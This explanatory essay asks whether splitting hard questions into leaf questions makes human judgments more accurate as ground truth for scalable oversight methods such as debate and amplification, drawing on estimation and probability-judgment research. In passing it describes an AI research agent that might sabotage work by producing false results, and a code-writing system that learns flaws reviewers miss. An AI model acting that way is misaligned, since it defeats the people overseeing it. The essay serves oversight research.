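# How question decomposition changes the accuracy of human judgments used as ground truth

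## Leaf questions and the assumption that people answer them correctly

Much of what AI systems learn about good work comes from people, who compare answers, mark mistakes, and approve or reject results. Developers train and score systems on these judgments and treat them as ground truth, meaning they assume the judgments are correct, whether or not they are. When the work is too long or too technical for a person to judge, a common response is decomposition, which means replacing one hard question with several narrower ones and combining the answers. The hard question is called the root question, and the narrow questions that a person answers directly are called leaf questions, because a diagram of the splitting looks like an upside-down tree.

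Take a company whose AI system writes changes to the program behind an online shop. Before a change goes into the main copy of the program (programmers call this merging), somebody has to answer a root question: "Is this code change safe to merge?" Suppose the change rewrites the login page. A reviewer could read all of it and give one answer, a holistic judgment. Or the company could put five leaf questions to people:

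- Does the change do what its description states?
- Would the automated tests catch a mistake in the new lines?
- Can text typed by a customer reach the database without passing a check?
- Does any other part of the program rely on behaviour that the change removes?
- Can the team restore the old version within ten minutes if something breaks?

The company merges the change only if all five answers are favourable. The favourable answer is "no" for the database question and the one after it.

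Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI work that people cannot reliably judge unaided. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has a research agenda on human error in supervision. AISI's *Cognitive Science* gives nearly the same example, in which a model writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. AISI's proposed remedy is to reduce harder problems to easier ones where human judgment is reliable.

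### Where human answers enter

Three proposals from 2018 remain the standard examples, and people have a different job in each.

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018), two AI systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements to win a human judge's verdict. Each side looks for a flaw in the other's case, so the dispute narrows until it reaches a point the judge can settle. The human's answer concerns that last point.

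In their clearest example, one debater, Alice, states how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for one of the halves must be false too, and her opponent Bob points to that half. Alice then has to split it again. After enough halvings, the dispute concerns a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Apart from some adding and subtracting, the judge answers only this one leaf question, which is enough to expose a false claim about the whole range. In the merging example, Bob might claim that a customer's text reaches the database, Alice could reply that a certain function removes anything dangerous, and the judge could then read only that function.

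Later versions keep people in the same place. In prover-estimator debate, the subject of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one system breaks a claim into subclaims, the other attaches probabilities to them, and human judgment comes in only in the final round. Debate has also had trials with real judges. In the experiment behind *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. That is a real gain, though still a long way from anything one would happily call ground truth. (It also measures verdicts on whole debates, which is not the same thing as accuracy on leaf questions.)

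*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification, in which a person splits a question into subquestions, passes them to copies of the current AI system and composes an answer from their replies. The system learns to produce the composed answer by itself, and the cycle repeats with the improved system. At first the copies are useless, so the person answers only questions simple enough to answer alone. The system learns these leaf answers first. The experiments tested only the system's learning, with a hand-written program in place of the human, on five algorithmic puzzles such as finding the distance between two points in a network. Christiano and colleagues state that these experiments do not show whether people can decompose real tasks.

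*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modelling. A person trains an AI system by rating its results, and for harder tasks gets help with the rating from systems trained earlier on simpler ones. To train a system that writes novels, the person would have helpers that summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. People rate the helpers too, so human answers enter at every level. The paper leaves open whether mistakes by a helper with a narrow task lead to larger mistakes in the next system, or whether training can reduce them.

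### People as an oracle

Theorists compress all of this into two letters. H stands for the people. It is an "oracle" in the computer scientist's sense, a box that takes in a question and returns an answer, with no view of what goes on inside. If X is the set of questions and Y the set of possible answers, then

H : X → Δ(Y),

where Δ(Y) is the set of probability distributions over the answers. A distribution is the right object because people vary. Of a hundred reviewers who look at the database question, perhaps 80 answer "no" and 20 answer "yes". M is the procedure that puts questions to H and combines the results, and M(H) is that procedure running with those particular people. The requirement is that M(H) is safe. This is a condition on the pair: a procedure that would work with flawless reviewers does not meet it if it approves dangerous changes with the reviewers the company actually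 has.

M is far too large to run in full. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) suggests that it might construct every possible breakdown into subclaims, follow each one to maximum depth and call on (simulated) human judges at every leaf. With five subquestions per question and ten levels, that makes 5¹⁰ leaves, or nearly ten million. In a debate, two strong debaters should find the one path that matters, so that a single leaf question gives the result the whole tree would have given. A person may therefore answer only one leaf question, but the case for trusting the outcome depends on how people would have answered all the others.

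The mathematics usually idealises people further. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) represents human judgment as an oracle that returns yes or no to each question. Its question tree must meet two conditions. The rule of combination must return the right answer to a question whenever it receives the right answers to the subquestions, and the right answer at each leaf must equal whatever the oracle returns. Together these conditions make the root answer correct, but the second rules out human error at the leaves by assumption. The theorems guarantee that the protocol will probably catch a false claim after enough runs, where "false" means false given the human answers. If people are wrong about the database question, the guarantee still holds, but with their wrong answer counted as correct.

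### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Suppose the company asks for a number: how many minutes would the team need to restore the old version? Let θ be the true figure, and let person i answer

θ + b + eᵢ.

The term b is the same for everybody. The term eᵢ differs from one answer to the next, has an average of zero and has variance σ². So eᵢ is random error, and b is systematic error, or bias. If the company averages n independent answers, the expected squared error of the average is

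b² + σ²/n.

Collecting more answers shrinks the variance term, σ²/n, towards zero but does not change the squared bias, b². If engineers tend to forget the time it takes to notice that something has broken, and so answer six minutes too low on average, the mean of a thousand answers will be precise but still about six minutes too low.

Asking more people a yes/no question can make the majority answer less accurate. If each reviewer independently has a 70% chance of being right, a majority vote of eleven reviewers is right about 92% of the time. But if a misleading comment in the code lowers that chance to 40%, a majority vote of eleven is right about 25% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 2% of the time.

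Whether an error counts as random also depends on whether one averages over repeated answers from one person or answers from different people. AISI lists idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flaws in reasoning and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error. A reviewer with an unusual distrust of some coding style will make the same mistake each time, so asking that reviewer twice doesn't help. Averaging over a panel of people with different quirks will cancel much of this error, but it won't remove a misconception that the whole profession shares.

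A system trained on thousands of noisy labels tends to settle near the typical label, so training averages out much of the random error. Irving and colleagues noted in 2018 that a system that learns directly from human answers cannot improve on them except by removing unsystematic errors. For M(H), then, random error can be corrected with more samples. To overcome systematic error, M has to reach the root answer through other questions that people answer correctly, without any signal that the original answers were wrong. Because this is so demanding, some theorists prefer to assume that people err on at most a small fraction of questions.

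### What the debate safety case requires of people

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues at AISI concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The company trains the agent using debate set up to reward honesty. The argument holds only if M's outputs are mostly true, which requires the human answers going into M to be accurate.

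The sketch requires less accuracy from people than the idealised theory does. Random errors should average out over training, so it claims only that human input has "bounded systematic error with respect to reality". Because a model that imitates the judges would decide the debates, the model's imitation must also have bounded systematic error with respect to the people.

Buhl and colleagues put no number on the bound, and they list what level counts as "low enough" among the open challenges. They have in mind empirical evidence, such as trial debates. In mathematics, researchers can compare human judgments with the truth, though the results may not carry over to fields where nobody can check the answers. In those fields, researchers can at least look for known biases, but they would miss unknown ones. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case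 to secure. They hope it can be improved with better tools, a better choice of judges and rules that let debaters block claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong.

Even if a company learned that its reviewers are systematically wrong on 3% of leaf questions, it would still not know whether to worry, because that depends on which questions they get wrong. A 3% error rate is fine if the errors fall on harmless questions, but far too high if they fall on database checks and the AI system has learned to write code with the flaws that reviewers miss.

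### Four premises inside one assumption

When asking whether decomposition gives better ground truth than a holistic judgment, it helps to split the assumption that people answer leaf questions correctly into four premises, because any one of them can fail while the others hold.

Each narrow question has to be easier than the whole, but a short question can still be hard. A reviewer can read the database question in seconds and need a day to answer it, because the customer's text may pass through code that the change never touches. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate over a proof thousands of pages long that narrows to one inference about "free functors", a term the judge has never met. The judge could check the logic of the step without knowing what the words mean. Irving and colleagues expected this to make readers uneasy, and treated whether people can judge such steps as an empirical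 question. Leike and colleagues built their scheme on the assumption that evaluating a result is easier than producing it. They made an exception for yes/no questions, where the result contains so little that checking it is no easier than working it out, and their solution is to require an explanation along with the answer. All five leaf questions in the merging example are yes/no questions. In AI safety research, some subtasks still require fuzzy judgment, and Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, call it an open question how much easier the subtasks are than the main task.

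The answer must not depend on how someone describes or presents the question. In practice, the set X contains specific wordings. "Can customer text reach the database without a check?" and "Does all customer text pass a check before it reaches the database?" are different inputs to H, and nothing in the notation forces their answers to be opposite. Psychologists have many reasons to expect that they won't be. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal et al.) points out that irrelevant alternatives shift people's preferences and that numbers they saw beforehand (anchors) skew their estimates. It argues that the same biases distort the feedback that trains commercial AI systems, and that researchers have rarely applied this literature to judgments of open-ended text. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al.) likewise warns that human evaluators' biases can lead to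 systematic errors in scalable oversight.

Errors on different leaves must not have a common cause. Suppose a reviewer believes that the shop's software cleans all customer text automatically, which was true until the last update. That reviewer gets the database question wrong, and probably also misjudges whether the tests would catch a mistake and whether other parts of the program relied on the old behaviour. The company then counts three reassuring answers as three pieces of evidence, although they all come from one false belief. Existing oversight schemes have no good method for recombining such correlated evidence, according to Bowkis and colleagues.

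Finally, the rule for combining subanswers has to preserve accuracy. Li and colleagues' condition on the rule covers only the case in which every subanswer is right, and rules differ greatly in how much a wrong subanswer affects the result. They give the example of a claim that stands if most of 99 published papers support it. One misjudged paper overturns the verdict if 50 papers support the claim, but it takes 17 if 66 do. The shop's rule, which requires all five answers to be favourable, is as fragile as a rule can be, because a single error among five favourable answers is enough to let a dangerous change through.

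The rule can also fail when every answer is correct. None of the five questions covers whether the new login page writes passwords into a log file, so a change that does this can pass. Leike and colleagues insist that a decomposition be exhaustive, since a system in training may push any aspect that nobody assesses in an arbitrary direction. Words can also change meaning between leaves, and Buhl and colleagues raise this weakness for schemes that consult people only at the leaves. Suppose that in the database question "the change" means only the edited lines, but in the question about the description it also includes an updated software library. Each reviewer can answer correctly, and the library still goes into the main copy without anyone having checked what it does with customers' text.

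## Estimating quantities in parts: when it helps and when it hurts

Researchers have tested decomposition longest on questions whose numerical answers can be looked up in an almanac. Because they know the correct answer, they can easily measure how far off each estimate is and whether estimating in parts reduces the error.

There are two basic ways to split a quantity. Additive decomposition divides it into parts and sums them. For example, the engineers at the online shop could estimate the time needed to restore the old version as six minutes to notice the fault, four to decide, five to run the restoration and three to check it, or eighteen minutes in total. Multiplicative decomposition expresses the quantity as a product, usually of a large familiar number and percentages or averages.

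Additive decomposition, in which estimates of the parts are summed, has been tested less. *Improving Time Estimation in Witness Memory* reports an experiment in which eyewitnesses slightly underestimated how long a whole crime had lasted. The sum of the same people's estimates for its segments was slightly too high, but closer to the actual duration.

A question from Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, shows how the multiplicative kind works. Some students had to say how many pupils dropped out of American high schools in 1969. Others answered four leaf questions instead: how many people lived in the United States, what percentage of them were in education, what percentage of those were in high school, and what percentage of high-school students dropped out that year. Suppose someone answers 200 million, 30%, 25% and 10%.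 The estimate is then

200,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 1,500,000.

The almanac's figure was 2,690,000. The estimate's error ratio is the larger of the two numbers divided by the smaller, or about 1.8. A perfect answer scores 1, and high and low misses are treated alike, so if the truth is 10, answers of 2 and 50 both score 5. The ratio allows errors about postcards to be compared with errors about families. But it doesn't show the direction of the error, so a typical error ratio of 5 could come from people whose guesses scatter widely around the truth or from people who all guess too low.

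### The first experiments

Armstrong and colleagues gave five questions of this sort to 151 students at Wharton, a business school. In each class, about half the students estimated the whole quantity directly and the rest estimated its parts. Two of the researchers and another professor had written the parts without knowing the answers. Splitting gave a lower median error ratio in eleven of thirteen comparisons, tied in one, and gave a very slightly higher ratio in the other. Nine of the differences were statistically significant.

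Estimating in parts helped most when people knew least about the quantity. For the number of families in the country, holistic estimates and estimates made in parts were both off by a factor of about 1.3, so there was little to improve. For the number of pounds of tobacco produced in a year (1.8 billion), the first group of students had a median error ratio of 103.2 when they estimated holistically and 2.1 when they estimated in parts. Across all groups, 64% of the holistic tobacco estimates were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of those made in parts.

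The hardest question concerned a contest in which Philadelphia schools sent a radio station as many handwritten postcards as they could. The students in one group missed by a factor of 831 holistically and 148 in parts, which is a great improvement and still a useless answer. (The true number was 66.5 million. The 1975 article misprinted it as 66.5 billion, and other papers repeated the figure for years without anyone raising an eyebrow.)

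MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic ran a similar study in 1988, with sixteen questions about things like imported cars and cigarettes, and also concluded that splitting improves accuracy. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) reanalyzed those data, sorting the questions by the size of the answer and by how much people disagreed about it. On six questions with answers of more than seven digits and wide disagreement, splitting reduced the median error ratio from 99.3 to 3.0. On five questions with smaller answers and better agreement, splitting raised it from 1.8 to 2.3. The other five questions fell into neither class.

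For this reanalysis, MacGregor and Armstrong averaged each group's estimates (using the geometric mean, which suits ratios) and then compared the average with the truth. Averaging cancels much of the random error, so an average that is still wrong by a factor of 99 reflects mostly systematic error. Asking about the parts instead removed most of that error. This is the best evidence in the literature that decomposition can reduce systematic error, as oversight schemes need it to, though only for one kind of question.

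### The 1994 experiment

MacGregor and Armstrong had chosen their cutoffs after seeing the data, so they ran a new experiment with 280 people recruited through an advertisement in a student newspaper in Oregon. They randomly assigned people to estimate quantities either as a whole or in parts, and collected 1,078 estimates on ten problems. They expected splitting to help when the answer was both very large and very uncertain, but had no firm prediction for the ordinary problems.

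| Quantity (United States unless stated) | True answer | Error ratio, holistic | Error ratio, in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Immigrants from Argentina in a year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area, square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.76 | 10.96 |
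| Pairs of athletic shoes made in a year | 23,400,000 | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents in a year | 24,100,000 | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made in a year | 124,000,000 | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world in a year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Splitting helped on five of the six large quantities and hurt on three of the four ordinary ones. The only individually statistically significant results among these were the gains for area, accidents and wheat and the loss on the Argentine problem. On the fourth ordinary quantity, the coin, splitting helped significantly. The evidence that decomposition makes easy estimates worse therefore comes from four problems, and mostly from the Argentine one.

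In the most striking row, car accidents, the published error ratio of 1.86 looks more like the error of the group's average, in which high and low answers cancel, than the average individual error. According to quartiles that MacGregor and Armstrong report separately, a quarter of the people who estimated car accidents in parts arrived at about 1.2 million or less, at least twenty times too low, and another quarter at about 63 million or more. With answers that spread out, the average individual error ratio cannot be below about 2.7. Either way, 1.86 is far lower than 93.

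A second result in the paper gets less attention but matters more for ground truth. After each answer, people stated the probability that it was within 10% of the truth. Those who answered holistically expected 38.9% of their answers to be that close, but only 10.9% were. Those who answered in parts expected 32.6%, and 9.0% were. They were slightly less overconfident, but no more of their answers were nearly right. Splitting got rid of enormous errors, which helps someone who needs to know whether a number is in the thousands or the millions much more than it helps a company that needs to know whether a restoration takes nine minutes or eleven.

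### Three conditions, and a question that failed them

MacGregor and Armstrong set out three conditions for splitting to work. The target should be hard to estimate, because splitting an easy one gains little. People should make smaller relative errors on the parts than on the target. And the errors on the parts should not have a strong positive correlation, because errors in the same direction compound when the parts are multiplied. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high, but if one is 20% too high and the other 20% too low, the product is only 4% too low. The last two conditions closely match two of the premises behind leaf questions.

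For the question about Argentine immigrants, the parts were no easier to estimate than the whole, and the errors did not cancel. MacGregor and Armstrong found that people's answers spread just as widely on each part as on the whole. The middle half of the holistic answers ran from about 2,000 to 20,000, a range that contains the true figure of 2,800. The middle half of the answers built from parts ran from about 4,000 to 550,000, so more than three quarters of the people who worked in parts overshot, many of them by a wide margin.

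MacGregor and Armstrong had assumed people would know one of the parts, the population of the United States, but the median error there was a factor of 1.97. That is far too small to explain an error ratio of 47, so the rest must come from the other parts. The split had replaced a question with a manageable four-digit answer with questions about a nine-digit number and some very small fractions, and the small fractions are a plausible cause. Getting from a whole country to 2,800 people means multiplying by about one in a hundred thousand, and MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to guess too high on very small numbers, just as they guess too low on very large ones. Someone who has no idea what share of the population arrives from abroad each year, or what share of arrivals is Argentine, may well write "1%" or "5%" because those feel small.

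By contrast, decomposition reduced the error ratio for the wheat question from 45.71 to 6.92. The answer has ten digits and few people have an intuition for it, but they agreed more about the parts than about the whole. The parts were also easier to estimate for the number of presidents, but the holistic answers to that question were already good.

These conditions are awkward to check in advance. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend piloting the question with about twenty people and comparing the spread of holistic and decomposed answers. They advise using the holistic version if people agree more on it. Their own data include a case where this advice fails badly. People agreed more on the holistic version of a question about car accidents, with the middle half of their answers between about 100,000 and 1.5 million, but the true figure was 24.1 million. They agreed because they shared an error,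 so a rule based on agreement would have kept the worst holistic question in the experiment.

People can also find a part easy to estimate and still get it wrong. In Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989), *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, people learned to construct their own decompositions to check someone else's estimate, but false beliefs about the facts they used seriously biased the results. The obvious remedy is to supply facts that are on record instead of asking people for them. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and Conquer?*, gave the population figure to their participants, who reported that the parts were easier to estimate than the whole. The later guide *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* makes the second condition a rule, advising a split only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the target.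 Accuracy seems the safer criterion, since people can be confident and wrong. The guide also recommends splitting the same target in several ways and reconciling the results.

Even for almanac questions, the benefit does not always appear. Burns (2023), in *Fermi problems as tools for understanding number generation and Benford's law*, gave people the same questions with and without sub-questions, and found no support for the prediction that the sub-questions would make estimates more accurate. ("Fermi problem" is the usual name in science teaching for an estimate built from rough parts, after the physicist Enrico Fermi.)

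### Events that need several steps

Many leaf questions ask for a probability instead of a quantity, and probabilities have their own version of multiplicative decomposition. If an outcome requires A, B and C all to happen, then

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

where the bar means "given that". This is the chain rule, and as mathematics it is beyond dispute. The difficulty lies in the words "given that". Suppose a dangerous flaw in the shop's login page reaches customers only if the automated tests miss it and then the reviewer misses it. The tests miss 20% of such flaws and the reviewer, taken over all flaws, also misses 20%. Multiplying those two figures gives 4%. But the flaws that get past the tests are the subtle ones, and the reviewer may miss 60% of those. The right answer is then 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%, three times as much.

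The best-known attack on reasoning of this kind is a post by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, takes as the main example a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver from August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies out to about 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures for the two that remained implied a 25% chance, and prediction markets said 74%. (Trump won the nomination.)

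Yudkowsky sees three errors in these estimates. First, people multiply unconditional probabilities when they should use conditional ones, and even those who know the rule adjust too little. It is hard to imagine that Trump has already won four times and to accept how wrong one's current view of the race would then be. Second, people forget that the outcome may be reachable by a route that skips a stage. Third, they prefer middling probabilities. Matching the markets required probabilities of about 90% and 80% for the last two stages, which would have sounded reckless to anyone who had learned to beware of overconfidence. A forecaster who lowers each true 90% to 80% gives a six-stage event a 26% chance when it should be 53%, and a ten-stage event 11% when it should be 35%. A sceptic can therefore make almost anything look unlikely by listing more stages, even when someone else supplies the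 probabilities.

Readers replied that the name conflates two claims, that breaking an event into stages is a fallacy and that making these particular mistakes while doing so is one. Yudkowsky shows only the second. Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's breakdown of the chances that freezing people after death will work, but several readers could not find the alleged errors in it. One reader doubted that the problem is common and worried more about people who are overconfident because of a flimsy model. Another recalled from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, that the top forecasters used the method "all the time" and that nobody there thought it inaccurate.

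None of this is strong evidence in either direction. One event happening after a 2% forecast does not show that the method is biased, and successful forecasters may succeed for other reasons. But the mechanism Yudkowsky describes is arithmetically sound. The post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that the same tendency to choose middling numbers inflates a probability when people add up alternative routes to an outcome. If ten separate ways for a code change to fail each have a 1% chance, and a reviewer never writes anything below 5%, the total comes to 50% instead of 10%.

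There is a third way to split a probability that largely escapes this problem. Choose some condition C that bears on the outcome X, and ask how likely X is if C holds, how likely it is if C does not hold, and how likely C is:

P(X) = P(X | C) × P(C) + P(X | not C) × P(not C).

A probability built from conditional parts is a weighted average of two judgments, so it always lies between them, and adding more conditions does not push it towards zero. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports two experiments in which graduate business students judged 32 general-knowledge questions both directly and through conditional parts. The probabilities built from parts were more accurate, and also more consistent when the students answered again. The paper's explanation is that combining the parts reduces random error and makes extreme answers more moderate. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer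 (1988) had earlier worked out the random error of such combinations mathematically in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*.

### Better questions or just more thought?

Forecasters have used decomposition far more than they have tested it. A 2006 review of research on judgmental forecasting by Lawrence and colleagues, quoted by the blogger niplav (2024), found surprisingly little work from the previous 25 years on whether decomposition improves accuracy. Studies compared it with a control group that forecast holistically "in only a few cases", and many proposals rested on "an act of faith". The review also cites Goodwin and Wright's warning that decomposition can reduce accuracy when the parts are more complex or less familiar than the whole, or when answering so many questions tires people out. *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments*, an early American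 study, similarly warns about "dogmatic decompositions" that sacrifice simplicity.

The clearest successes Lawrence and colleagues found were in forecasting time series, such as monthly sales. Edmundson (1990) built a program that made people identify the trend and the seasonal pattern before forecasting. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), the resulting forecasts were significantly better than unstructured ones and about as good as those of statistical methods. Forecasting a time series is very different from estimating the probability that an election is called, so these results may not carry over. niplav first titled the review *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, then changed it to *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, which seems fairer, after a reader objected that the evidence against decomposition was equally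 weak.

A commenter on the original post raised the most difficult objection, that decomposition is "highly confounded with effort". People who answer six questions think longer than people who answer one, and the extra thought may explain the entire gain in accuracy. If so, a company could pay reviewers to take more time instead of designing leaf questions.

niplav's own test illustrates the problem. On 100 forecasting questions, an early version of GPT-4 scored better when it had to multiply conditional probabilities than when it answered directly. But the instructions for direct answers forbade it to write anything except the probability, so only one of the two methods left any room for reasoning. niplav had expected splitting to lose, and afterwards guessed that it does push probabilities towards zero but makes up for it by forcing deeper thought.

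In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) asked 96 people in Spain about three events, including whether Theresa May would call an election within 30 days. Participants first estimated the probability directly. They then estimated how likely May was to win and how sure of winning she would have to be before she called an election, and finally estimated the probability directly again. The researchers combined the two middle answers using four different formulas. Three produced better forecasts than the first direct answers. The fourth, which always predicted 0% or 100% unless the two answers were equal, did worse.

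One of the winning formulas cannot return a probability below 27% or above 73%, whatever people answer. The scoring rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a formula that pulls every forecast towards 50% will improve poor forecasters' scores regardless of what they said about the parts. Gomez and colleagues note that the formulas seemed to help the worst forecasters and harm the best. Participants who changed their direct answer at the end also improved, but everyone did the tasks in the same order, and no comparison group spent ten minutes rethinking their answer without breaking the question into parts. With only three events, luck could also have affected the results a good deal.

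For quantities, there is better evidence that effort does not fully explain the benefit of splitting a question. Armstrong and colleagues told their third group of students to use the full fifteen minutes. Holistic answers to the three hardest questions were about twice as accurate as in the second group (for tobacco, the median error ratio was 9.0 instead of 18.0). This is what one would expect if time helps, although the groups also differed in wording, question order and the offer of a prize. Splitting still lowered the tobacco ratio to 5.7, but it did not help on the easier question about school dropouts.

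Extra thought does not always help. Lichtenstein and MacGregor (1984), in *Structuring as an Aid to Performance in Base-Rate Problems*, used problems in which people tend to ignore how common something is to begin with. Participants who only listed relevant factors did no better than the control group. A step-by-step procedure helped on one of two problems. A tutorial worked best, but only 42% of answers to the first problem and 31% of answers to the second came within 0.10 of the correct probability.

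In the strongest recent test, *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026) worked with 60 groups of four people in Argentina. They randomly assigned half the groups to break each estimation problem into smaller ones and the other half to share and combine their initial guesses. All groups had up to five minutes per question in a chatroom. The groups that split the problem made modestly smaller errors, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The confidence interval for this difference just includes zero, although the main significance test favoured splitting (p = 0.039). In a separate study of 125 groups, estimates from longer conversations were not significantly more accurate, which is evidence against time alone explaining the gain.

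In another experiment, all participants had to split the problems into parts, half working in groups and half alone, and the groups improved more. People in groups more often said that a figure was too high or too low, and more of these remarks were associated with smaller errors afterwards. Decomposition lets other people see the intermediate guesses and object to them. A company loses this benefit if it sends each leaf question to a different reviewer who never sees the others. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues caution that all their questions had numerical answers, and that it is unclear whether the results extend to questions with categorical answers, such as yes or no.

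## How listing the parts of an event changes its judged probability

When a leaf question asks how likely something is, the answer depends on what people know and on how much detail the question gives. Suppose the company behind the online shop wants to know how likely its new login page is to fail in its first week, and suppose any failure would have exactly one cause. The company can ask reviewers how likely the page is to fail. It can ask how likely the page is to fail "because of a fault in the new code or because of a fault somewhere else". Or it can ask about the two kinds of fault separately and add the answers. Logically, all three methods should give the same number, but in practice they usually give three different ones.

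A packed description names an event as a whole, and an unpacked description lists its component cases. Judgments are subadditive if the probability people assign to the whole event is less than the sum of the probabilities they assign to its parts, and superadditive if it is greater.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description A has a support, s(A), which measures how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If exactly one of A and B must be true, the judged probability of A is

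P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Support can be based on statistics, such as a murder rate, or on an impression, such as how well a student's personality fits the stereotype of an engineer.

The theory's other assumption concerns unpacking. If A₁ and A₂ are separate cases that together make up A, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

A packed description, which names an event as a whole, never has more support than its unpacked form, which lists the event's parts. Rottenstreich and Tversky (1997) added that a list people judge as one item gets at most as much support as its parts get in total when people judge them separately. *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997) gives two reasons why a list can add support. It may remind people of cases they would have overlooked, and it may give more weight to cases they would have considered anyway.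 *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) compares the effect to the measured length of a coastline, which increases as the map gets more detailed.

In the login page example, using invented values, "the page fails" has a support of 6 and "the page works all week" has a support of 4. Listing the two kinds of fault raises the support for failure to 9. Each kind of fault has a support of 5 when judged alone.

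| What reviewers judge | Support for it | Support for the alternative | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page fails | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| The page fails because of the new code or something else | 9 | 4 | 0.69 |
| The page fails because of the new code | 5 | 7 | 0.42 |
| The page fails because of something else | 5 | 7 | 0.42 |

The last two rows add up to 0.83, so the same event gets a probability of 0.60, 0.69 or 0.83, depending on how the company asks. The 7 in those rows is the support for "anything else". When reviewers judge only the new code, this alternative covers both the other faults (5) and a week without failure (4), which would have a total support of 9 if taken separately but have less when grouped together. Each part's probability therefore rises both because the part is named and because its alternatives are not.

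Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect. If the question lists the ways the week could go well, and this raises their support from 4 to 6, the judged probability of failure falls from 0.60 to 0.50.

### Deaths, diagnoses and prognoses

In a study that Tversky and Koehler reported, people put the probability that an American death was due to cancer at 18%, to a heart attack at 22% and to some other natural cause at 33%, for a total of 73%. Other participants judged the probability of a natural cause, which covers the same deaths, at 58%.

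Listing the parts of an event can change its judged probability even when nobody adds up separate estimates for the parts. Rottenstreich and Tversky found that people thought "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" a more likely cause of death than "homicide". They also described a criminal trial and asked for the probability that it would not end in a guilty verdict. The median answer was higher when the question mentioned "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury", presumably because some people had not thought of a hung jury.

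Redelmeier and colleagues tested whether experts are also susceptible to this effect in four experiments with physicians and medical students. In one, 59 hospital doctors at Stanford read about a 22-year-old Hollywood actress who arrives at the emergency department with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them, chosen at random, gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a list that also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. All the doctors knew that the patient had only one condition, so the probabilities should add up to 100%.

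The doctors gave "none of the above" 50% on the short list, but gave the diagnoses it covered a combined 69% on the long one. Because the total was fixed, this increase had to lower the probability of other diagnoses, and gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. Appendicitis is a well-known cause of pain in that area, so the doctors surely knew of it, but they gave it less weight when they had to think of it themselves. Part of the shift may also reflect a tendency to spread probability evenly over the listed options. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* mostly replicated this tendency, though in weaker form.

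The second experiment leaves little room for forgetting. It concerned a 67-year-old retired farmer who has had a heart attack, and 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv each judged one of four possible outcomes:

- dying in hospital: 14%
- surviving the hospital stay but dying within a year: 26%
- living for one to ten years: 55%
- living for more than ten years: 69%

The physicians' probabilities for the separate outcomes total 164%, with a 95% confidence interval from 134% to 194%. Redelmeier and colleagues attribute the excess to attention, because each question highlighted one future period and left the others in the background. No physician can have forgotten that people may live for more than ten years, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation. The physicians also knew that colleagues were judging the other outcomes, so they had little reason to take the question as a hint that the outcome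 they were judging was likely.

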